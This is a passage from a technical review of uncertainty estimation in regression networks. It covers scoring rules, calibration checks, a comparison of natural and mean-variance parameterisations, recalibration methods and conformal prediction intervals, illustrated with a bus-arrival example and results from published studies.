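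The interval score is a proper scoring rule. This means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. If every other forecast has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. The interval score is not strictly proper for whole distributions, because it depends only on the two ends of the interval. The NLL is strictly proper, and so is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for distributions with a finite mean:

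CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt.

F is the predicted cumulative distribution function, and the integral measures its distance from a step at the observed target. For a Gaussian, the CRPS is

σ·[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The result is in the units of the target, and if the prediction is a single number, it equals the absolute error.

For large errors, the NLL grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. The CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence much less. If the mean is right and the predicted variance shrinks to zero, the expected NLL goes to infinity, but the expected CRPS rises only 41% above its best value, so a good CRPS is weak evidence against variance collapse.

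All of these scores depend on the accuracy of both the mean and the variance, and on how noisy the task is, so an NLL of 1.3 is neither good nor bad by itself. Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only if the models predicted exactly the same cases.

Scores also change very little near their best value. If every σ is 10% too small, the expected NLL rises by only 0.012 and the CRPS by 0.3%, while the mean squared standardised error rises from 1 to 1.23. This helps explain why proper scoring rules mostly failed to detect a 10% reduction of every σ in simulated predictions in a benchmark by Wibbeke and colleagues, which counted the change as detected if a score worsened by at least 3%. Measures based on coverage usually detected it. Two models with similar NLLs can therefore differ noticeably in calibration.

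### Scale and ranking

Some uses of predicted variances require only that they rank the predictions by uncertainty. For example, a bus company might want people to check the least certain tenth of its predictions. A selective-prediction curve tests this ranking. We sort the predictions by σ, remove the most uncertain ones step by step and plot the RMSE of those that remain. If the variances rank the predictions well, the curve falls as we remove more predictions.

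Suppose a second bus model predicts variances of 0.01 on the ring road and 0.09 in the city. Both are 100 times too small, but they are in the right order. Removing the more uncertain half of the trips reduces the RMSE from 2.24 minutes to 1 minute, as it would with the correct variances. Multiplying every variance by the same positive number does not change the curve. The next table compares both models with the correct variances.

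| Measure | 5 for every trip | 1 and 9 (correct) | 0.01 and 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared standardised error | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 89% | 90% | 13% |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 63% | 50% | 5% |
| ENCE | 0% | 0% | 900% |
| Mean width of 90% intervals | 7.36 | 6.58 | 0.66 |
| Interval score at 90% | 10.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| NLL, without the constant | 1.30 | 1.05 | 48.2 |
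| CRPS | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.49 |
| RMSE without the most uncertain half | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model's variances have the right scale on average, but they are all equal, so they provide no ranking. The second model ranks its variances perfectly but makes them far too small, and multiplying them by 100 would correct all of them. No single factor could correct the first model's variances.

Software often compares the selective-prediction curve with an "oracle" curve, which removes the predictions with the largest actual errors first. Pernot argues against this because even correct variances can't predict the order of individual errors. If we pick one ring-road trip and one city trip at random, the ring-road trip has the larger error about 20% of the time. Pernot instead proposes drawing a random error for each prediction from a distribution with its predicted variance, calculating the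 curve, and repeating this about 500 times. If the variances are right, the real curve should match the average simulated one. This comparison also tests the scale of the variances. For the second model, the simulated curve would be ten times too low.

### Targets that are not Gaussian

Coverage depends on the shape of the noise as well as its variance. Suppose nine buses in ten arrive 1 minute earlier than predicted and the tenth arrives 9 minutes later. The errors average zero and their variance is 0.9·1 + 0.1·81 = 9, so a model that predicts σ = 3 has both the mean and the variance right. Its one-σ interval would contain 68% of targets if the errors were Gaussian, but it contains 90%. Its 99% interval, which extends 7.7 minutes either side, also contains 90%, and all the buses outside it arrive later than predicted.

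Heavy tails, meaning more very large errors than a Gaussian allows, are a more common problem. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to have variance 1, the coverage is:

| Interval | Gaussian | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.67σ | 50% | 61% |
| ±1σ | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| ±1.96σ | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ±3σ | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The 61% is close to the 63% that the first bus model had with Gaussian noise and wrong variances. Quantile calibration on the whole dataset can't reliably distinguish the two cases, but grouping by input can.

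The agreement at 1.96σ also holds for other degrees of freedom. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) shows that coverage stays within half a percentage point of 95% for any Student's t with more than three degrees of freedom and the right variance. One-σ coverage was too high on all 33 datasets of material properties. At 95%, 18 of the 23 datasets that Pernot considered testable passed, and the other five had at most 97% coverage. For errors like these, 95% coverage is a good test of the variance, but passing it doesn't justify the model's one-σ or three-σ intervals.

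Heavy tails also make the mean squared standardised error unreliable. With Gaussian errors, its standard error is √(2/N), or 0.045 for 1,000 targets. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom, the squared standardised error has infinite variance, so this formula fails and a few extreme errors can dominate the average. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions on the reliability*, estimates the sampling error by bootstrapping (recalculating the average on random resamples of the test set). In simulations, the bootstrap estimate also became unreliable when the tails were very heavy.

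Training on the Gaussian NLL can find the correct variance even when the noise is not Gaussian. But a correct variance does not then guarantee reliable intervals, which may require replacing the Gaussian quantiles.

### Errors of the mean

Every check so far compares the variance with (y − μ)², which includes any error in the predicted mean. In the earlier example, where the predicted mean is 33 minutes for trips that average 30, a predicted variance of 25 passes, but the true noise variance of 16 fails with a mean squared standardised error of 1.56. These checks can support a variance as a description of prediction errors, but not as an estimate of the noise alone. Checking a noise estimate requires simulated data with known noise, or repeated measurements at the same input.

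Coverage can also be close to correct when the predicted mean is wrong. With a predicted mean of 33 and a variance of 25, the 90% interval runs from 24.8 to 41.2 minutes and contains 90.2% of trips, but 9.6% of trips fall below it and only 0.3% above. The average standardised error, which should be zero, is −0.6 here. Reporting it for each group is useful because positive and negative errors in different groups can cancel in the overall average.

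### Which checks support which claim

Whether a model's predicted variance looks right can depend on the measure used. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to models for 16 real datasets, and in nearly every case at least one measure improved while another got worse. They recommend the ENCE as the main measure, but the first bus model would get a perfect score on it. It is safer to decide what the variance is for and choose the checks before seeing the results.

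| Claim | Checks on held-out data |
|---|---|
| The variance is right on average | The mean standardised error is near 0 and the mean squared standardised error is near 1, within sampling error. Coverage at 95% is a useful second check if the errors have heavy tails. |
| The variance is right for each kind of input | The same checks hold within groups based on the inputs and within bins of predicted variance, with enough targets in each. |
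| The variance is useful for ranking | The selective-prediction curve falls clearly below the one for removing predictions at random. |

Claims about intervals also require checking coverage at every level in use, with targets above and below the interval counted separately. Two models should be compared by a proper score on the same targets, preferably the NLL if overconfidence would be harmful.

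## Does the natural parameterisation give better predictions?

The loss is convex in η1 and η2, but training adjusts the network's weights, so only experiments can show whether the natural parameterisation gives better predictions. The strongest results in its favour come from Immer, Palumbo and colleagues. Their method also changes the regularisation and adds epistemic uncertainty to the predictions, so the effect of the parameterisation has to be separated from the effects of these changes.

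### Natural outputs with a Laplace approximation

Immer and colleagues give the weights in each layer l a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision δₗ. A large δₗ keeps that layer's weights close to zero. Training minimises the NLL plus, for each layer, ½δₗ times the sum of its squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay with a separate strength per layer.

Training returns a single set of weights, θ*. The posterior is the distribution of plausible weights given the data and the prior, and for a deep network nobody can calculate it exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, whose covariance matrix C is the inverse of the curvature of the regularised loss:

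C⁻¹ = Σₙ JₙᵀHₙJₙ + diag(δ).

Jₙ contains the derivatives of η1 and η2 with respect to the weights for training example n, and Hₙ is the Hessian of the log-partition function A.

C is a valid covariance matrix only if the curvature is positive in every direction. In a direction v, one example contributes

vᵀJᵀHJv = (Jv)ᵀH(Jv).

Jv is the change in the two natural parameters when the weights move along v. H is the covariance matrix of y and y², so (Jv)ᵀH(Jv) is never negative. It is zero if moving along v leaves both outputs unchanged, so the sum over examples is only guaranteed to be positive semidefinite. Adding the positive δₗ makes it positive definite.

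The Hessian in μ and σ² gives no such guarantee. For the bus, μ = 3, σ² = 4 and the target is 5. Suppose a weight lowers the mean by 1 and raises the variance by 2 per unit increase. This example's curvature for that weight is 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.125 = −0.125, which would imply a negative posterior variance. In natural parameters, the same weight lowers η1 by 0.625 and raises η2 by 0.0625, and the curvature is 0.375. Immer and colleagues converted the outputs of a mean-variance network so that they could test both parameterisations without changing the rest of the method.

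### Empirical Bayes and the predictive variance

Empirical Bayes chooses the prior precisions from the training data. It looks for the δ that gives the data the highest probability after averaging over all the weights that the prior allows. This probability is the marginal likelihood, and the Laplace approximation to its logarithm is

log p(data | δ) ≈ log p(data | θ*) + log p(θ* | δ) + ½ log |C| + (P/2) log 2π,

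where P is the number of weights. The first term measures the fit. For a single weight w whose loss has curvature h from the data, the terms that depend on δ are

½ log(δ/(h + δ)) − ½δw².

The first part favours a narrow prior, which puts less probability on weights that the data rule out. The second part favours a wide prior if w is far from zero. With h = 100, the best δ is about 3.9 for a weight of 0.5 and about 62 for a weight of 0.1. A layer whose weights are already small therefore gets stronger regularisation.

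On the tabular datasets, Immer and colleagues updated the precisions every 50 passes through the data and used the marginal likelihood to decide when to stop. This requires only one training run and no validation data. On their image tasks, the method took 9 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for a grid search over regularisation strengths.

For a new input x, the closed-form predictive variance is

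J_μ(x) C J_μ(x)ᵀ + σ²(x),

where J_μ(x) contains the derivatives of the predicted mean with respect to the weights. The first term is epistemic: it is the variance of the mean as the weights vary over the posterior. The second is the learned noise variance. For the bus routes with 400 and 4 recorded trips, combining the 4-minute noise with epistemic uncertainties of 0.2 and 2 minutes gives total standard deviations of 4.005 and 4.47 minutes.

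The formula treats the learned noise variance as exact, although it is uncertain too. This simplification seems to make little difference. On eight tabular datasets, the average test score differed by at most 0.03 from the score obtained by sampling natural parameters from the posterior.

### Separating the three changes

The eight datasets come from the UCI repository. On each one, Immer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, using 20 different random seeds. They set the regularisation either by empirical Bayes or by a grid search, which uses a tenth of the training data to pick one strength for all layers. A point prediction uses only the learned variance, and an averaged prediction adds the epistemic term.

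The scores below are average test log-likelihoods, which are NLLs with the sign reversed, so higher is better. "MV" stands for the mean-variance form.

| Dataset | Grid search, point: MV | Natural | Empirical Bayes, point: MV | Natural | Empirical Bayes, averaged: MV | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.88 | −2.57 | −6.03 | −2.51 | −2.47 | −2.36 |
| Concrete | −3.96 | −2.95 | −3.62 | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.93 |
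| Energy | −1.06 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.71 |
| Kin8nm | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| Naval | 3.88 | 6.69 | −10.9 | 6.68 | 6.38 | 6.66 |
| Plant | −2.85 | −2.76 | −2.83 | −2.77 | −2.79 | −2.76 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.95 | −2.26 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
| Yacht | −0.60 | −0.87 | −1.27 | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.51 |

The two grid-search columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the output form. The natural form did better on five datasets, did worse on one, and tied on two.

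With empirical Bayes and point predictions, the natural form scored better on seven of the eight datasets, but much of the gap came from a fall in the mean-variance scores. On naval, the mean-variance score dropped from 3.88 with grid search to −10.9 with empirical Bayes, while the natural score barely changed. This is probably because empirical Bayes sets the regularisation for a model that averages over weights. A point prediction doesn't average, so it can be overconfident.

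The −10.9 also has a standard error of 8.01. No method averaged above 6.69 on naval, so such a large spread probably means a few of the 20 runs failed very badly while the rest were reasonable.

Averaging removes most of the difference. On naval, it raises the mean-variance score from −10.9 to 6.38. The closed-form average leaves the predicted mean unchanged, so variances that were far too small must have caused most of the loss. Among all the methods tested, the averaged mean-variance form scored best on five datasets and the averaged natural form on two. (The best score on naval came from the natural form with grid search and no averaging.)

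The natural form did predict the mean more accurately on naval. With grid search, the mean squared error on standardised targets was 5.67 for the mean-variance form and 0.001 for the natural form. An error above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. The 5.67 has a standard error of 5.2, so again a few failed runs probably account for most of it. With empirical Bayes, the errors were 0.027 for the mean-variance form and 0.001 for the natural form. On the other datasets, the differences were small and neither form was consistently better. For example, the natural form's error was lower on Boston (0.102 compared with 0.136) but higher on wine (0.652 compared with 0.621).

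Natural outputs can also produce badly overconfident variances. When Immer and colleagues replaced the full curvature matrix with the K-FAC approximation, which takes less computation, the score for the natural form's point predictions on the wine dataset fell from −1.00 to −5.41 (standard error 3.54). Averaging raised the score to −0.94.

### Rotated images

The image tasks are again to predict the rotation angle of digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). Besides the class-dependent noise, Immer and colleagues tested noise that grows with the angle and noise with a constant standard deviation of 10 degrees. The scores are again log-likelihoods.

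| Images and noise | Grid search, point: MV | Natural | Empirical Bayes, averaged: MV | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, by class | −5.56 | −5.42 | −5.30 | −5.30 |
| Clothing, by class | −5.37 | −5.44 | −5.34 | −5.34 |
| Digits, by angle | −4.56 | −4.16 | −3.85 | −3.73 |
| Clothing, by angle | −4.06 | −3.78 | −3.66 | −3.66 |
| Digits, constant | −5.38 | −4.26 | −4.09 | −4.06 |
| Clothing, constant | −4.18 | −4.06 | −4.02 | −4.00 |

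With grid search, the natural form was better on five of the six tasks. With empirical Bayes and averaging, the two forms tied on three tasks, and the natural form was better by 0.02 to 0.12 on the others. With empirical Bayes and point predictions instead of averaging, the two forms were within 0.02 of each other on every task.

The largest gap, on digits with constant noise, arose because the mean-variance network predicted the mean poorly. Its RMSE was 51.8 degrees, no better than always predicting zero, while the natural network's was 14.3 degrees. With empirical Bayes, the mean-variance network reached 12.7 degrees, so better regularisation fixed the failure without changing the parameterisation.

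### Exact targets in particle physics

Bahl and colleagues tested the natural form without the Laplace approximation or empirical Bayes. Their networks predicted the squared amplitude for 1.1 million simulated collisions in which two gluons turn into two photons and a gluon. This target is calculated, so it has essentially no noise. They trained the networks on 70% of the data, using squared error, the mean-variance NLL or the natural NLL as the loss.

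The mean-variance network was the most accurate, followed by the one trained on squared error and then the natural network. Its predicted variances also covered a much narrower range. Bahl and colleagues take this as a sign of more stable training, but a narrower range is an improvement only if the real errors also vary that little from input to input.

They attribute the lower accuracy to the absence of noise. All the remaining error is then misfit, which in the natural form affects both outputs and makes optimisation harder. Since μ = η1σ², a 1% error in the variance shifts the mean by 1% unless η1 has an offsetting error. Networks on this dataset can reach typical relative errors of about 0.003%, so the errors in the two outputs would have to cancel almost perfectly. If σ is around 0.00003, η1 must be on the order of a billion to give a mean of 1.

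This may explain why the natural form did well on naval, which also has very little noise. The model's typical error there was about 3% of the target's standard deviation, so η1 needed to reach only about 1,000.

When Bahl and colleagues added 5% noise to all the amplitudes, the two NLL losses performed similarly and squared error was still worse. They suggest that the natural form may help only where the noise level varies between inputs. The image results don't support this, since the natural form had its largest advantage over the mean-variance form when the noise was constant.

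### Small labelled datasets in atmospheric science

In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict properties of air-pollution particles that take a lot of resources to measure or simulate. They use active learning, in which the model's uncertainty helps determine which examples to label next. In the main experiment, they predicted an index of how evenly chemical species are spread across particles, using data from 1,000 simulated scenarios. They began training with 100 labelled scenarios and added 30 in each of 20 rounds.

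One of their baselines is called "Natural Laplace", after the method of Immer and colleagues, but its description covers only the natural-parameter outputs. Every baseline used the same kind of ensemble (a group of separately trained networks whose predictions they average). The comparison therefore tests the output form, not the full Bayesian method.

The natural form had a lower R², the share of the target's variance that the predicted mean explains, than the plain mean-variance NLL under all ten rules for choosing examples. With the selection rule that Jiang and colleagues propose, the best R² was 0.562 for the natural form and 0.730 for the mean-variance form. Part of that gap could come from the selection itself, because poor variances lead to poor choices of new data. However, the natural form also scored lower under random selection, which doesn't use the variances, with 0.656 against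 0.730.

The training settings may have put the natural form at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues tuned the settings once and used the same ones, including an initial learning rate of 0.0001, for every loss. The gradients of the two forms scale differently with the variance, so the same learning rate may not suit both. The result is still a reason not to swap the output layer while keeping everything else the same.

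*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports the opposite. It describes the natural form as "much more stable" throughout its experiments and uses only that form in its reported results. Its direct comparison uses a simple dataset and a small three-layer network, so it gives little evidence of how large the benefit is on real data.

### Large networks with rescaled variances

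Jordahn and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of the two forms in large modern networks. It covers 13 prediction targets:

| Dataset | Targets | Network | Training / held-out / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | ten properties of molecules | PaiNN, a graph network | 110,000 / 10,000 / 10,381 |
| UTKFace | age from a photograph | ResNet50 | 19,284 / 2,410 / 2,412 |
| California Housing | house prices | FT-Transformer | 13,209 / 3,303 / 4,128 |
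| Year | release year of a song | FT-Transformer | 370,972 / 92,743 / 51,630 |

They trained each model three times on the molecules and photographs and five times on the tabular data. After training, they multiplied all of a network's variances by one number, chosen to minimise the NLL on the held-out data.

On test data, each form had the lower NLL on six targets, and they tied on Year. (Lower is better for all the scores in this part.) On α, a molecule's polarisability, the mean-variance form scored −1.36 and the natural form −1.29. Most of the gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. The two clear exceptions are ZPVE, the zero-point vibrational energy, where the natural form was ahead at −4.92 compared with −4.81, and heat capacity, where the mean-variance form was ahead at −2.02 compared with −1.98. The errors of the predicted means differed by less than 3% on every target.

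The two forms also gave nearly equivalent predicted intervals. Jordahn and colleagues ranked nine methods by interval score on every target, at four levels from 80% to 99%. The mean-variance form had an average rank of 6.02 and the natural form had 6.04. Their 95% intervals contained 95.8% and 96.0% of the test targets, respectively.

Before the rescaling, both forms were extremely overconfident on most of the molecular targets and on the photographs. The natural form was less overconfident on α, with an NLL of 11.2 compared with 127, but more overconfident on the photographs, with 54.9 compared with 27.4. It had the lower NLL on nine of the 13 targets, so its variances may collapse somewhat less on average, but without the rescaling they were still unusable on most targets.

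### When the choice matters

The natural form is most useful for small networks whose variances will be used without averaging or rescaling. In the tests by Immer and colleagues, it avoided several severe failures of the mean-variance form. Using it is an easy precaution when there is no held-out data to detect or correct such failures.

If held-out data are available, rescaling is the more dependable fix for variances that are too small everywhere. It works with either form, but it can't fix a flat mean. If a comparison with the squared-error baseline shows that the mean is flat, the natural form is another option to try, as is stronger or weaker regularisation.

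The mean-variance form is the better default when targets are nearly exact and the network must predict them very precisely, because its mean doesn't depend on two large outputs cancelling. It is also easier to use in an existing training pipeline, because the learning rate already suits it.

Anyone comparing the two on a new problem should tune the learning rate separately for each and train with several random seeds. The median and the worst run are more informative than the average alone. On the naval dataset, an average of −10.9 could come from a method that usually works but occasionally fails. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone would notice a failed run before using the model.

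## Are learned variances calibrated on familiar data, and what repairs them?

At a minimum of the training loss, the predicted variances match the squared errors on average over the training set. They no longer match on new data once the network has fitted the noise in its training targets. Methods for correcting the variances with held-out data range from multiplying them by a single factor to fitting a new variance output.

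### What a minimum guarantees on the training set

The last layer of most networks is linear, so each output is a weighted sum w · h of the features h that the earlier layers compute. One feature is normally the constant 1, and its weight is the bias. When training without regularisation reaches a minimum, the derivative of the total loss with respect to every last-layer weight is zero.

In the natural parameterisation, η1 = w · h, and the gradient for η1 is μ − y. The chain rule multiplies this gradient by h, so at the minimum

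Σ (μ − y)h = 0,

where the sum runs over the training examples. This is one equation per feature. For the constant feature, it means that the errors add up to zero. If another feature is 1 for city trips and 0 for ring-road trips, the errors also add up to zero in the city.

Statisticians have long used this result for generalised linear models, which have only one linear layer. Insurers want the property because the fitted model's prices then add up to the claims in the data used for fitting, as Wüthrich (2026) describes in *The Balance Property*. The property generally fails when the linear layer outputs something other than the natural parameter. In the mean-variance form, for example, the condition is Σ (μ − y)h/σ² = 0, so the errors cancel only after weighting by the precision.

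For a log-variance output s = log σ², the loss is ½s + ½(y − μ)²exp(−s), and its derivative with respect to s is ½(1 − (y − μ)²/σ²). If s is also linear in h, then at the minimum

Σ (1 − (y − μ)²/σ²)h = 0.

For the constant feature, this means that the mean squared standardised error is exactly 1, so the network passes the simplest calibration check on its training data, however wrong its variances are elsewhere.

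The natural form with an exponential link has the same property, although its gradient looks different. The condition for the constant feature is Σ (1 − (y² − μ²)/σ²) = 0, and y² − μ² equals (y − μ)² + 2μ(y − μ). Since μ/σ² = η1 = w · h, the extra term sums to 2 Σ η1(y − μ) = 2w · Σ (y − μ)h, which is zero by the first condition. For the other features, the extra term need not sum to zero.

These conditions require an exact minimum of the loss. Weight decay adds a term proportional to the weights to the gradient, early stopping ends training before the gradients reach zero, and the loss has no minimum when the predicted variance collapses. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) reports that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent fail the balance property, and multiplies their predictions by a constant to restore it.

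### Why the match fails on new data

Even an exact minimum of the training loss is weak evidence of calibration on new targets. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) makes this point for generalised linear models, where estimation error can break the calibration conditions on a test set.

Ordinary linear regression shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we fit p weights to n targets whose noise variance is v. The average squared error on the training targets is v(1 − p/n), because the fit follows some of the noise. On fresh targets at the same inputs, it is v(1 + p/n), because the noise that the fit followed is now an additional error. A variance fitted to the training errors is therefore too small by a factor of about

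(n + p)/(n − p).

The factor is 3 when there are half as many weights as targets and 19 when there are 90% as many, and it grows without limit as p approaches n. The training and test inputs are identical, so distribution shift isn't the cause. These figures are for linear regression, but a deep network that can fit every training target has the same problem.

Laves and colleagues saw the gap develop while training a network on medical images. Stopping at about the 50th pass through the data would have left the variance roughly unbiased, but the mean was still improving on test images then. A network trained until its mean is most accurate will therefore probably need its variance corrected.

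### How wrong the variances are

Jordahn and colleagues measured the size of the problem in large networks for the 13 prediction targets described earlier. The next table gives the test NLL for six of them, before and after multiplying all of a network's variances by one number fitted on held-out data. "MV" is the mean-variance form. The last column gives the approximate factor by which its σ had been too small, calculated from the improvement in its NLL.

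| Target | MV, before | Natural, before | MV, after | Natural, after | σ too small by (MV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules: HOMO energy | 281 | 264 | −1.94 | −1.91 | 24 |
| Molecules: internal energy U | 27.8 | 25.4 | −2.86 | −2.99 | 8 |
| Molecules: ZPVE | −4.49 | −4.56 | −4.81 | −4.92 | 1.6 |
| Age from photographs | 27.4 | 54.9 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 7 |
| House prices | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.546 | 0.596 | 1.4 |
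| Release year of a song | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 1.2 |

The worst case in the table is the HOMO energy, the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital. Its scores of 281 and 264 have standard errors of 173 and 100, which are too large to show that either form collapses more. Both forms are unusable until corrected, and then they perform almost equally well.

The two tabular datasets at the bottom needed little correction. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training those networks when the held-out error of the mean had not improved for 17 passes, which happened very early. They suggest that the networks had not yet begun to fit individual training targets, so nothing had caused the variances to collapse.

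A single factor corrects only the scale of the variances, so the result also depends on whether they still distinguish easy inputs from hard ones. For most of the molecular targets they did, since removing the predictions with the largest variances lowered the average error of the rest. On the HOMO energy, the rescaled mean-variance network scored −1.94, compared with −1.69 for a network with one variance for all molecules. On U, the corresponding scores were −2.86 and −2.84, because the learned variances were nearly constant and rescaling can't restore differences that the network never learned or has lost. The same was true of three closely related energies.

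Smaller networks on tabular data are also often miscalibrated. Dheur and Ben Taieb trained networks on 57 datasets with between 135 and 50,000 examples, and compared each network's quantile calibration error with simulated errors for a perfectly calibrated model. They report rejecting calibration on 11 datasets after correcting for the number of tests, but also report p-values of zero for most of the 57, which would imply far more rejections, so the exact count is doubtful. The networks predicted mixtures of three Gaussians, which can fit skewed or heavy-tailed noise, so the miscalibration did not result simply from assuming a Gaussian.

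### One scale factor

The simplest repair multiplies every predicted variance by the same number γ. Levi and colleagues proposed it for regression, by analogy with a standard correction for classifiers. We keep the network fixed, compute its predictions on N held-out examples, and choose γ to minimise their average NLL. Without the terms that do not involve γ, this is

½ log γ + m/(2γ), where m = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ².

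The derivative is 1/(2γ) − m/(2γ²), which is zero at γ = m. The best factor is therefore m, the mean squared standardised error on the held-out data. If m is 16, every σ is multiplied by four. In natural parameters, the same correction divides both η1 and η2 by γ.

Because γ is a single number, estimating it takes little data. With Gaussian errors, 200 held-out targets determine γ to within about 10% and σ to within about 5%. Heavy-tailed errors make the estimate noisier, because a few very large errors can dominate the sum.

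The held-out data should ideally play no part in training. Both Laves and colleagues and Jordahn and colleagues also used theirs to decide when to stop training the mean, so the held-out errors may be slightly too small. The effect is probably minor, since the data affected the weights only through the stopping point, and both groups evaluated the result on separate test data.

Laves and colleagues tested the method with three architectures on each of four medical tasks: estimating the share of tumour cells in breast tissue, estimating age from hand scans, locating surgical instruments in video, and finding the position and angle of a needle. The factor for σ was above 1 in all 12 combinations, ranging from 1.46 to 6.07. Adding an epistemic term, estimated from repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off, lowered the range to 1.26 to 3.98, so this term supplied only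 part of the missing variance.

For one network that estimated age from hand scans, the 90% intervals contained only about half the test targets before rescaling. Rescaling improved them considerably, and across all the tasks the 99% intervals then contained about 99% of the targets. Some of the narrower intervals became too wide, which can happen when the variance is correct but the errors are not Gaussian.

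Rescaling can also narrow the intervals. In *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (2026), the uncorrected variances were too large. Rescaling them by a single factor, fitted on a separate calibration subset, reduced the average variance on test data from 0.264 to 0.126 and a measure of quantile miscalibration from 0.09 to 0.02. Random parts of this network were switched off at prediction time, so its variance did not come purely from a Gaussian head. Because learned variances can be too large or too small, estimating the factor is better than widening every interval as a precaution.

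### Isotonic and quantile recalibration

If small variances need a different correction from large ones, a single factor is not enough. Isotonic regression replaces it with a non-decreasing function from the predicted variance to a corrected one. The procedure is:

1. Sort the held-out predictions by predicted variance and list their squared errors in that order.
2. Wherever a squared error is smaller than the one before it, replace both with their average.
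3. Continue averaging neighbouring groups until the list never decreases.
4. For a new prediction, look up the corrected variance at its predicted variance.

Suppose four held-out examples have predicted variances 1, 2, 3 and 4 and squared errors 1, 6, 2 and 9. The middle two errors are out of order, so we replace both with their average, which gives corrected variances of 1, 4, 4 and 9. Each corrected variance is the mean squared error of the held-out examples that share it.

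*Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) shows that the steps in the isotonic correction give many predictions exactly the same variance, which makes sorting them into bins arbitrary and measures such as the ENCE ambiguous. The correction also has no data to fit outside the range of held-out variances. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), it transferred poorly to atomic configurations with unfamiliar energies.

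The extra flexibility of isotonic regression brought little benefit in Jordahn and colleagues' experiments. On house prices, it improved the mean-variance network's NLL to 0.415, compared with 0.546 for a single factor. On most molecular targets, the two corrections performed about equally well. On the photographs, isotonic regression was worse for every method, and the natural form's NLL rose from 3.41 to 9.23, with a standard error of 5.94. This is probably because the lowest step of the isotonic fit can be based on a few held-out examples that happened to have tiny errors. The least-squares fit can then set the variance there near zero, which the NLL penalises heavily on new targets.

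Laves and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a small neural network as the recalibration function. On the breast-tissue task, which had only 600 images for recalibration, the network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11% to 0.36%. A single factor raised the error to 0.15%, so neither correction helped this model, which was already fairly well calibrated.

Quantile recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities instead of the variances. Kuleshov and colleagues replace each predicted probability p with the share of held-out targets that fall at or below their predicted p-quantiles. If 5% of held-out targets fall below their predicted 1% quantiles and 95% fall below their predicted 99% quantiles, the new 90% interval runs from the old 1% quantile to the old 99% quantile. They fit the replacement function by isotonic regression, again on separate data to limit overfitting.

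This method can correct skewed or heavy-tailed errors, which changing the variance cannot do. The corrected distribution is no longer Gaussian, and its density depends on how one smooths the replacement function. Dheur and Ben Taieb found that joining the held-out points with straight lines made the NLL significantly worse, while a smooth curve improved calibration without a large increase in the NLL.

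Dheur and Ben Taieb also compared recalibration with penalties for miscalibration during training. Recalibration gave better quantile calibration, but the penalties usually gave a better CRPS, partly because the experimenters had limited how much a penalty could worsen it. Using both did not significantly improve calibration further, and it increased the CRPS and the NLL.

Predicted variances can satisfy quantile calibration even when they are unrelated to the noise, and quantile recalibration inherits this weakness. Levi and colleagues give an exact example in which the targets are standard Gaussian. Each prediction is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose width is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian number drawn independently of the target. The target divided by this width has a standard Cauchy distribution, so every predicted quantile is right on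 average even though the widths are random.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives up on describing the whole distribution and instead guarantees the coverage of an interval. For a Gaussian head, the usual version works as follows:

1. Compute the score |y − μ|/σ for each of n held-out examples.
2. Sort the scores and take q, the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input, report the interval μ ± qσ.

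With 199 held-out examples and a target coverage of 90%, q is the 180th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 possible ranks, so it is at most q with probability 180/200, or 90%. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) states the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α. The argument doesn't require Gaussian noise, a good mean or a good variance. With fewer than nine held-out examples, the rank needed for a 90% interval is larger than the number of scores, so the interval has to be infinite.

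The probability is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples. For one particular set of 199, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 2 percentage points.

A bad variance makes the intervals inefficient and their coverage uneven. The simplest score, |y − μ|, ignores σ and gives every input an interval of the same width. In the bus example, with variances of 1 on the ring road and 9 in the city, the 90% interval would extend 3.84 minutes either side of the mean and contain practically all ring-road trips but only 80% of city trips. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, say the common remedy is to divide the score by an estimate of the local variability. Dividing by the correct σ gives both routes 90% coverage.

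The average interval can be shorter if coverage is allowed to differ between the routes. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a score that adds log σ to half the squared standardised error, which amounts to the Gaussian NLL. Compared with dividing by σ, this score shortens intervals where the variance is high. For the two bus routes, it reduces the average width from 6.58 to 6.27 minutes, but coverage becomes 96% on the ring road and 84% in the city. Dividing by σ is preferable if intervals should be as reliable for city passengers as for anyone else.

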